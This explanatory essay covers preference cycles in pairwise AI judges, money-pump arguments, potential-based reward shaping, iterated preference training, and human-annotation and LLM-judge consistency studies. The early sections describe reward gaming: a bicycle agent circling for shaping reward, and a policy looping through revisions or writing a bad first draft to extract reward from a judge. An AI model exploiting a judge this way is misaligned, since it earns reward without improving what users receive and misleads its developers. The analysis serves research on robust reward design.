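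A judge that reports only which response wins makes the problem worse. If a win scores 1/2 and a loss scores −1/2, then two steps up and one step down total 1/2 for any ranking of three responses. Scoring by log-odds instead removes the profit whenever a Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences, because the two steps up of 1 each then cancel the step down of 2. The three groups' loop still gains 3 ln 2 under this rule. A loop is therefore profitable when the scores around it add up to more than zero, which depends on the scoring rule as well as the preferences.

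Economists apply a similar test to shoppers. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) looks for a money pump in purchase records by adding up, over all periods t,

pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t))

where pᵗ is the list of prices in period t, xᵗ is what the shopper bought then, and σ reshuffles the periods. The records contain a pump if some reshuffling makes the sum positive. Suppose someone buys an apple when apples cost $2 but none when they cost $1. A trader could sell this person an apple for $2 and buy it back for $1, which earns a dollar and leaves everyone with the same apples as before.

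Whether a trader can pump money from a shopper is closely tied to whether a simple utility function, the value of the goods plus the money left over, can explain the shopper's purchases. The paper therefore suggests measuring how far a shopper departs from such a function by the most money a trader could extract. For a judge, the equivalent would be the most a policy could earn by going round a loop of responses.

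### The bicycle that went in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It received a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

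Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short track. Every move loses 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal is worth.

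An extra reward meant to guide learning is called a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which shaping rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for moving from state s to state s′ according to the formula

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this extra reward does not change which policies are best. Ng and his coauthors also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

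On Klassen's track, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 solve the problem. A forward move still adds 3 to the reward, but a backward move now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, which is the true reward for two moves.

The loop's profit vanishes because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Without discounting, the loop of three answers earns

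[Φ(C) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(B) − Φ(C)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(B)] = 0

just as it did with differences in a scalar reward. On a longer path, all the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to forces such as gravity. Climbing a hill takes the same energy against gravity by any route, and a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height.

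Discounting changes the sum but not the conclusion. A path of T steps now earns γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), which depends on the path's length and its two ends. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of −10 for A, a three-step loop from A back to A earns 2.71, the same as staying at A for three steps. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, so every path from the same start earns the same amount, −Φ(start). The extra reward therefore lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the best action unchanged.

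The Hodge decomposition splits a judge's payments into a ranking part and a cyclic part. The ranking part consists of differences in a potential, which sum to zero around any loop, so all of a loop's profit comes from the cyclic part.

The theorem needs amending for tasks that end after a set number of steps. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues explain in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that the term γᵀΦ(end) remains in the total for these tasks, and that it can change the best policy because the agent can influence where it finishes. Grzes corrected this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step.

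Developers may want that leftover term when a policy revises answers. If they reward only changes in a reward model's score, without discounting, the policy's total reward is r(last answer) − r(first answer). It does best by finishing with the highest-scoring answer, and Grzes's correction would leave it nothing to learn from. But if the policy also writes the first draft, it can get more reward by starting with a bad one, even though no loop is profitable.

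Using a potential also means going back to a scalar reward. If developers replace the judge's rewards with differences in a fitted score, the policy can no longer gain reward by going around a cycle, but the misranking that comes from fitting scores to cyclic preferences returns.

### Training against a rival

Some methods reward the policy for beating a baseline. If the baseline always writes A, the best response is C, which wins 2/3 of the time. As long as the baseline stays fixed, training ends there, even though B would beat C. If the developers instead make each new policy the next baseline, the policy moves from C to B, the best response to C, and then to A, the best response to B. Each new policy beats its predecessor 2/3 of the time, but after three rounds the developers are back to the policy they started with.

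This loop arises because the developers keep changing the opponent, whereas in the revision loop the policy itself cycles. Each round trains the policy against a single opponent, so no policy accumulates reward by cycling or learns to cycle. The developers waste computing time, even though a chart of each policy's win rate against the previous one would show steady progress.

In practice, a KL penalty stops the policy from moving all the way to the best response in each round. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when such training converges. They study identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the policy's win probability against sampled responses, minus a KL penalty. Besides the penalty's strength, τ, two settings matter. λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy rather than a fixed source. α is how closely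 the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 (the reference never changes) to 1 (the reference is always the previous round's policy).

Suppose each response in the cycle beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and both the fixed source and the original reference model give the three responses equal probability. If the policy starts close to this even mix, but not exactly at it, it oscillates and never settles whenever

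α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

For the three groups, a is 1/6. If all the sampled responses come from the current policy and the reference model never changes, the policy oscillates when τ is below about 0.10. With α at 0.9, this threshold rises to 0.22. With α at 1, the policy oscillates at any τ, because the penalty then limits the size of each step but never pulls the policy back towards a fixed point.

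Chen and colleagues also prove that training settles from any starting point if the penalty is strong enough. For the three groups with a fixed reference model, a τ above about 0.14 is enough. The earlier example with τ at 0.5 would therefore settle at the even mix.

They ran the same updates on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Over 3,000 rounds, a higher α or a weaker penalty made the policy swing more widely, on average, on the cyclic sets. On the consistent sets, the same changes concentrated nearly all the probability on the top response. These calculations covered four responses at a time and didn't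 involve training a language model. The experiment supports the theory of how training behaves on a cycle, but it can't show how common cycles are, since picking qualities at random can itself create them.

A policy that keeps circling may still have a stable average. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a game between two policies, with a payoff of the win probability minus 1/2, the same quantity as in the revision loop. It shows that for repeated IPO and a similar method called SPPO, the average of the policies from all rounds converges, but the latest policy does not. Developers normally use the latest policy, and using the average would mean running every past model at once.

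Policies can also beat each other in a cycle when the judge is consistent. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the larger one. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Developers limited to these three policies would find no winner. A policy free to write any number would always write 9, so this cycle comes from the limited choice of policies. The cycle among A, B and C is different, because every response loses to some other one.

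### Whether foresight would protect the evaluator

*Money-Pump Arguments* tests the reply that someone who looks ahead would refuse the trades. It uses backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back. Suppose someone holds A and will be offered C for A, then B for C, and then A for B plus a small fee. They would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they would refuse the second offer. They therefore accept C at the first offer and stop there, having paid nothing.

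Defenders of the argument respond by changing the offers. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's version, the trader repeats any offer the person refuses, so refusing no longer guarantees that they keep what they have. Backward induction then leads the person to accept all three trades and lose money. But this reasoning assumes that they would still trust themselves to choose rationally after a series of irrational choices, which is doubtful.

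Another version puts the fee first and doesn't need the doubtful assumption. The person can pay to keep A. If they decline, they are offered B, and if they decline B, they choose between C and A. At the last choice they would take C over A, so at the one before it they would take B over C. Declining the first offer therefore leads to B, so they pay to keep A, although they could have kept it for free by declining every offer.

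Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a pump that doesn't depend on predictions about later choices. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry for a small fee she is willing to pay, and to swap her strawberry for chocolate and her chocolate for vanilla for free. Each swap gives her a flavor she prefers, whether or not she accepts the other two, so she accepts them all. She ends up with the same three flavors and less money. She can foresee this, but refusing any one swap would leave her with a flavor she likes less than the one offered.

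Dougherty acknowledges two limits to the argument. It applies only if Jones's preference between two flavors doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer, and only if accepting one swap doesn't cause her to accept the others. If refusing the first swap would make her refuse the rest, she should refuse it.

None of these refinements is needed against a frozen pairwise judge that scores each comparison separately. Its only input is the prompt and two responses, so it has no information about earlier or later revisions and no way to refuse a trade. Philosophers call this kind of choosing "myopic," and the simplest money pump works on anyone who does it. Dougherty's two conditions also hold automatically, because the score for replacing A with C is the same whatever else the policy has written, and one comparison doesn't change how the judge handles the next.

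The developers, however, can anticipate the loop and guard against it. They could give a single reward at the end, based on the probability that the last answer beats the first. Going round the loop would then earn nothing, and with the three groups a policy starting from A could earn at most 1/6, by finishing at C. They could also subtract a penalty for each revision. A penalty above 1/6 makes the loop unprofitable, but it also discourages any real improvement that fewer than 2/3 of annotators would prefer. Or they could include the revision history in the judge's input, so that it can give a lower score for returning to an earlier answer. This would work only if the judge used the history reliably.

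### Theorems, states and histories

Critics say there are no "coherence theorems" of the kind AI safety writers have often cited, which would prove that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose an option worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rely on assumptions about how people choose, and those assumptions may be false. For example, people may be unable to rank two options and yet not consider them equally good. If their other preferences are consistent, they can avoid being exploited by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

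This objection is a good reason to doubt that advanced AI systems must end up with consistent preferences. It doesn't affect the revision loop, where the payment rule is given and the profit is the sum of three payments. The judge also couldn't avoid exploitation in the way the critics describe, because it gives a probability for every pair and keeps no record of rejected options.

A different objection is that returning to the starting point may not be a loss. Someone might happily pay to move to the coast every summer and back to the city every winter. Their preferences look cyclic if the options are places, but not if they are whole histories, such as a year with a summer by the sea. Similarly, a professor who enjoyed changing contracts might think the $60 well spent.

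*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that we must limit how finely we divide outcomes. If "A, when I could have kept A for free" always counted as a different outcome from A, any series of choices could pass as consistent. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever a rational person would have to be indifferent between them.

In the revision loop, the policy's reward is a sum over the whole history of revisions, and a policy that circles forever is consistently maximizing that sum. But the user receives only the last answer, and A is the same text after thirty revisions as it was after none. If the user also values the steps along the way, as a student might when a tutor returns to an earlier explanation, coming back to A does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting the judge.

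## Human annotation data: how often comparisons contradict each other

The examples so far assumed cyclic preferences. It is hard to measure how often real people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because several other patterns look similar. A majority's preferences can be cyclic even when no member's are. Someone may answer the same question differently when it is repeated or reworded. Two people may also disagree, which isn't an inconsistency if each has a steady ranking. The best evidence about cycles comes from psychology and economics experiments in which people chose between gambles. The figures from AI feedback datasets mostly measure how often people reverse their own answers.

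### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Kenneth May published an early experiment on cyclic preferences in 1954. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky lists it among seven experiments that found no significant violation of transitivity, so he tried to design options that would reliably produce violations. Studies that count cycles typically ask many people to make each comparison once, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explain in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011).

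Tversky used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble offered 25 cents less than the one before it, but a 1/24 higher chance of winning. The cards showed the chances as the black part of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to pick the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other on the list, but the better chance when they were far apart. The reader of the kettle answers followed a similar rule, ignoring differences in detail until they were large enough to notice.

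Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each of them compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student chose each gamble over the next one down the list in 75% to 85% of trials, but chose the last gamble over the first in 85%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A also beats C at least half the time. Five of the six violations were significant by Tversky's test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

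These rates come from people selected because they showed the pattern. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the same gambles, but only six did when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. Tversky kept 15 of the 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to the size of difference each student seemed to notice. In the students' majority choices, 30.7% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 19.9% that transitive preferences and chance together would have produced.

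### How many cycles errors produce

That 19.9% may seem high for people with no cyclic preferences, but a small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose an annotator always ranks A above B and B above C, but makes a mistake on 10% of comparisons, independently each time. There are two ways to produce a cycle:

- The annotator gets only A–C wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%.
- The annotator gets A–B and B–C wrong but A–C right, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%.

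If an annotator compares every pair among three responses and gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e). This is 9% when e is 10%, 16% when e is 20%, and 25% when the annotator guesses every time. The chance rises with more responses because there are more comparisons to get wrong. With five responses and ten pairs, an annotator with a 10% error rate has a 45% chance of producing at least one cycle.

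An annotator asked the same question twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18% when the error rate e is 10%. In this simple model, cyclic triples have probability e(1 − e), so they are half as common as reversals. They are rarer if A and C are easier to tell apart than the other pairs. If the error rate is 20% on A–B and B–C, lowering it from 20% to 5% on A–C reduces the chance of a cycle from 16% to 7%.

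Repetition removes this kind of error. If an annotator with a 10% error rate compares a pair 20 times, the wrong response wins a majority in fewer than one in a million such sets. Errors this rare could not have produced the cycles in the choices of Tversky's students, but the students may not have had a single steady ranking.

### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student who repeatedly asks a supervisor to choose between two meeting places. The supervisor picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. She teaches in three buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. Her rankings from the three buildings match those of the three groups of annotators, but one person holds all three at different times.

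Changing rankings can't explain every pattern. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so however often someone's ranking changes,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The supervisor's choice rates add up to exactly 1, so they only just pass.

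By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students was significantly inconsistent. The student described above passed because their worst triple came to 1.15, which could easily happen by chance with 20 trials per pair. Even for weak stochastic transitivity, Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution and that only one violation was significant.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both from the same student, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers also reanalyzed 107 datasets that pooled choices across people, including May's, and found four significant violations. Counting cycles would have been misleading, because one student produced 55 cyclic triples out of a possible 200 in one set of gambles,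 about as many as guessing would, without a significant violation. The student with the two significant violations produced only 29 in one of those sets.

Passing shows only that changing rankings could explain the choices. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but followed each preference only two-thirds of the time, would also pass. The method also assumes that each choice is a fresh random draw from the person's rankings, as Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. People who keep one ranking for a whole session would violate that assumption.

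### Using response times to find real cycles

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the time people take to choose to distinguish genuine cycles from errors. People tend to choose more slowly and make the most errors when they are nearly indifferent, so if a cycle came from errors, at least some of the choices in it should be slow. The test counts a preference for A over B as established only if, for every time limit, people chose A at least as often as B among the choices made within that limit. A cycle counts as genuine if every preference in it passes this test. The proof allows for any pattern of errors and for rankings that change, but it assumes that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger.

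They applied the test to two existing lottery experiments, one with 60 people and the other with 30. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. The response times showed that this cycle was genuine. The test could not confirm another participant's cycle, which had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%.

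Participants' majority choices contained, on average, 20.8% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 15.4% in the smaller one. The test confirmed 19% of these cycles as genuine in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller one, or very roughly 4% and 6% of all possible cycles. The true rates could be higher, because the test leaves the other cycles undecided. But the experiments were studies of transitivity violations, so these aren't rates for everyday choices.

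How often people's choices form cycles depends heavily on the options they are given. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern. Researchers still disagree about whether Tversky's own gambles produce intransitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way Tversky predicted, but *Risky decision making* (2016) cites several recent studies that did not reproduce the pattern. Part of the disagreement is probably about whether a majority cycle within one person counts as intransitivity if changes in that person's rankings could explain it.

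The answer matters less for training a reward model, which learns only from the choices. Each of the supervisor's choices is sensible, but no scalar reward fits all of them. More labels would remove cycles caused by errors around a stable ranking, but they would not remove the cycles in her choices.

### Ratings that change when the question comes back

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves in two AI feedback datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers took pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.91%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (35.66%) in PluriHarms, none of which is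 a preference cycle.

Both figures include differences that aren't contradictions. In PRISM, the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix reports that 54.94% of pairs are inconsistent in a much larger PRISM pool with the same similarity threshold. The rate is nearly the same for loosely similar and identical prompts, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between the responses.

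The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and PluriHarms predicts different ratings for the two prompts in four of those pairs. One of the four asks for a mild and a graphic description of children abusing a cat. These four pairs account for 392 of the 673 observations. By the appendix's definitions, annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 27% of the 392, or about 106 cases. The count of 240 inconsistencies includes these cases, even though they match the paper's prediction.

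The other three pairs are a better test because the two prompts in each pair should get about the same rating. In these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Ratings differing by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
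| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The app differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so averaging more ratings would remove them. For the reactor, however, one wording raised the average by 15 points, and more ratings would only measure that effect more precisely.

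### Why annotators contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for explanations in the 44 PRISM cases where someone had rated the same response from the same model twice and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real opinion but had to give a number. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

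Another 14 cases were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. An annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a rating of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last case was a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

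The researchers could not know what the annotators were thinking, so they inferred these causes from the content and the scores. Because they also considered the type of content when classifying, their finding that every inconsistency about greetings and similar small talk was a non-attitude partly reflects their method.

Repeating questions would not reveal every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently and still disagree. With enough such differences, the majority's preferences could form a cycle that no test of individual annotators would find.

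### What removing inconsistent annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority's verdict. They measured each PluriHarms annotator's consistency by comparing how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little of the difference in consistency, so developers couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

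They then simulated panels of five annotators, who voted on whether each prompt was harmful. The paper reports that leaving out the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix gives counts instead: 17 verdicts differed from those of panels drawn from all annotators when the panels came from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

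These results show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the excluded annotators were wrong. The measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of one prompt. An annotator who separates mild privacy problems from severe ones therefore looks less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt near 100. This could partly explain why the consistent annotators seemed stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

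### Why most feedback data cannot show a cycle

A preference cycle takes at least three comparisons among the same three responses. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so they can't show how common cyclic preferences are. Rankings like those used for InstructGPT can't show a cycle either. Ghafouri and colleagues add that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Without repeats, it is hard to estimate how often annotators make mistakes, and therefore how many cycles to expect from error alone.

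Combining votes from different prompts avoids part of the problem. The Chatbot Arena analysis did this by comparing models instead of individual responses. Researchers could do the same for answer styles by checking whether short answers beat medium ones, medium ones beat long ones, and long ones beat short ones. But if those results came from different prompts, a cycle might only mean that different questions call for different lengths.

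A more direct test would have the same people compare all three pairs among three responses to each prompt, and repeat some of the comparisons. If cyclic triples were more than half as common as reversals, errors around a steady ranking would be unlikely to explain the cycles, unless the responses furthest apart in the ranking were also the hardest to compare.

The gamble experiments can't replace this test. Their designers chose options likely to produce cycles, so ordinary responses might produce fewer. But they might also produce more, because responses differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways, and annotators can shift their attention among these from one comparison to the next. AI judges are easier to study because researchers can have them compare every pair as many times as they like.

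## Audits of trained evaluators: cycles and contradictory scores

Researchers can count cycles directly in a language model used as a pairwise judge by having it compare every pair among three answers, in both orders, on hundreds of prompts. Scalar reward models cannot rank fixed inputs in a cycle, so researchers instead reword the inputs and check whether the scores still agree.

### How often pairwise judges produce cycles

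*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* counted cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions on which a judge compares different models' answers. For each pair of answers, the researchers averaged the judge's probability that one is better over both orders of presentation. Their simpler measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers are intransitive. It ignores the size of the violation, so if the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a 49% chance that A beats C counts the same as a 0% chance.

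The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, is about how far the probabilities depart from a Bradley-Terry model. It predicts each comparison from the other two:

predicted log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

The deviation is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. The divergence is zero when the two match.

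A very confident judge can have a high deviation without any cycles, so the simple count is easier to interpret. The three groups of annotators from the theory sections do form a cycle, with 2/3 majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. The formula predicts 20% for each of these preferences instead of 67%, and the deviation is 0.116. A judge that gives A over B, B over C and A over C a probability of 99% each has perfectly ordered preferences, but its deviation is higher, at 0.130. This is because A and B both beat C by the same margin, so the formula predicts a tie between them.

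The researchers chose four trios of models with different gaps in quality:

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | Intransitive with GPT-4-Turbo | Intransitive with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Both judges are old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. A judge that guessed every time would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than guessing. A judge with a fixed ranking and an error rate of 4% to 9% would produce cycles at about the same rates as GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three models were close in quality, though each row of the table comes from just one trio. The row for similar models is probably the most relevant to training, where the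 judge usually compares several answers from the same policy.

The cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions. Among 20 models, they found no case where one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. A few cycles appeared when they asked the judge only once per pair, in a random order. Even without cycles, the ranking of the 20 models depended on which model the others were compared with.

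This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for training. A leaderboard averages over many prompts, so a few cyclic judgments have little effect on it. But a policy gets a separate reward for each prompt, and can learn to answer one kind of prompt differently from another.

### Why newer rates are hard to compare

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, propose a measure called the Cycle Incidence Rate. A judge compares every pair among four responses to a prompt, and each comparison becomes an arrow from the better response to the worse one. Ties produce no arrow. The rate is the share of prompts on which the arrows contain a loop. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for evaluators, it was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The paper also gives a maximum of 6.7% in one place, so the exact values are uncertain.)

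These rates aren't directly comparable with the AlpacaEval ones. GPT-5.2's 5.0% is for sets of four responses, which contain four triples and count as cyclic if any triple is, while GPT-4-Turbo's best result of 4.0% is for single triples. A judge that has a fixed ranking and gets 2% of comparisons wrong at random produces a cycle in 2.0% of triples but in 5.8% of sets of four. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2's rate corresponds to an error rate of about 1.7% and GPT-4-Turbo's to one of about 4.2%, so GPT-5.2 may well be the more consistent judge.

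The responses differ too. RewardBench 2 compares a good response with worse ones, which should make some of the comparisons easy. A cycle there may also involve only the bad responses, in which case the judge still picks the right winner. Language models wrote all the AlpacaEval answers. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges for intransitivity on questions that need long answers. Most of these questions came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers.

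The way a metric treats ties also affects a judge's score. In the Cycle Incidence Rate, a tie removes a preference between two responses, which can hide a cycle but never create one, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have a perfect rate of zero. About 8% of comparisons in the RewardBench 2 tests were ties. *TrustJudge*, by contrast, counts some patterns with ties as violations. To compare two judges fairly, researchers would need to give them the same responses, in sets of the same size, and treat ties the same way.

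A judge can have a low cycle rate and still judge poorly. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues tried five versions of the instructions for the judge Qwen3-32B and found that accuracy and consistency did not always improve together.

### Order effects

A judge that favors the answer shown first can produce false cycles. The usual remedy is to have it judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

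Suppose a judge's log-odds for the first answer are its real preference plus a fixed bonus of 2. If its real preference for A over B is 0.5 (a 62% chance), it gives A a 92% chance when A comes first and an 18% chance when A comes second. The average is 55%. As long as the bonus is the same in both orders, the average is above 50% whenever the real preference favors A, so averaging removes every cycle that such a bonus could create. But it also pulls preferences towards 50%, where a small amount of noise can reverse them.

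The AlpacaEval rates already include this correction, so a simple preference for the first position cannot explain the cycles that remain. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that, for stronger judges, averaging both orders worked better than showing each pair in one random order, with reductions of 17% to 44%. It concludes that position bias is an important cause of intransitivity but not the only one.

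Some training methods correct for position bias in the reward itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to judge responses by them. To train a policy with this judge, they compare each sampled response with the policy's own most likely response, in both orders. The response earns 1 if it wins both times, 1/2 if it wins once, and 0 if it loses both times. A judge that always picked the first position would give every response 1/2, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

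Xu and colleagues also train policies with DPO, keeping only the pairs where the judge picks the same winner in both orders. This is stricter but discards data. With a judge as sensitive to order as GPT-5.2 was in one of the tests described earlier, the filter would remove more than half the pairs, and it would probably remove close pairs most often.

### Comparing answers or scoring them separately

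Developers could avoid cycles by asking a judge to score each answer separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether this also makes judgments less sensitive to irrelevant features. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, and recorded which answer a judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering, and asked the judge again. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

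Some of these flips may be reasonable, since nobody checked whether the rewritten answers were as good or bad as before. In a cleaner test, the researchers wrote prompts with exact formatting rules, which a program can check, and produced pairs of answers that both followed every rule. They told the judges to consider only the formatting and to call a tie if both answers did equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

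This reluctance to call ties is a likely source of cycles. When three answers are equally good and a judge still picks a winner in every pair, something other than quality must decide each choice. If the choices are random, a quarter of triples will be cyclic. If one feature, such as assertiveness, decides them all, the judge will rank the answers consistently but by the wrong criterion. If different features stand out in different pairs, the judge can produce a cycle every time, as the reader of the kettle answers did.

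A judge that scores answers separately and gives nearly every one a 6 out of 7 will rarely change its verdict because of flattery, but it will also miss real differences between answers. The flip test measures whether verdicts change, not whether they are accurate, so it cannot distinguish such a judge from a robust one. In the *Tournament-GRPO* experiments, policies rewarded by comparisons wrote better long answers than policies rewarded by separate scores. The four judges here are fairly old and small by current standards (the largest has 72 billion parameters), so the gap between 35% and 9% may differ for newer ones.

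### Whether the cycles are random

Liu and colleagues argue that judges' cycles are mostly random errors. They assume that there is a correct overall ranking. Correct comparisons support one another, because A over B and B over C together imply A over C. A wrong comparison conflicts with several correct ones, so it tends to appear in more cycles. If this is right, people can use cycles to identify which judgments to discard. They built a training method on this idea.

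The theory, however, assumes that a correct ranking exists, and under that assumption almost any cycle must be an error. Only data can show whether real judges have such a ranking.

Some of the data fit the random-error view. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models were close in quality, where a judge with a steady ranking would make the most mistakes. The cycles also disappeared in the averages over all instructions, so the models had no strong overall tendency to beat one another in a circle.

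Other results point to systematic causes. In the AlpacaEval study, researchers read the judge's output probabilities directly instead of sampling individual verdicts, so sampling noise can explain little of the intransitivity. When language models stated their own choices, they violated strong stochastic transitivity on every dataset tested, which independent noise around a single set of scores can't explain. Distractors such as assertiveness also pushed judges in a predictable direction.

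Part of the disagreement is about the word "random." A judge's mistakes may follow no obvious pattern from one prompt to the next, yet recur every time it sees the same two answers. Asking it again would not help catch these mistakes, but comparing its verdict with its other verdicts might, so the filtering idea could work even if the errors are consistent.

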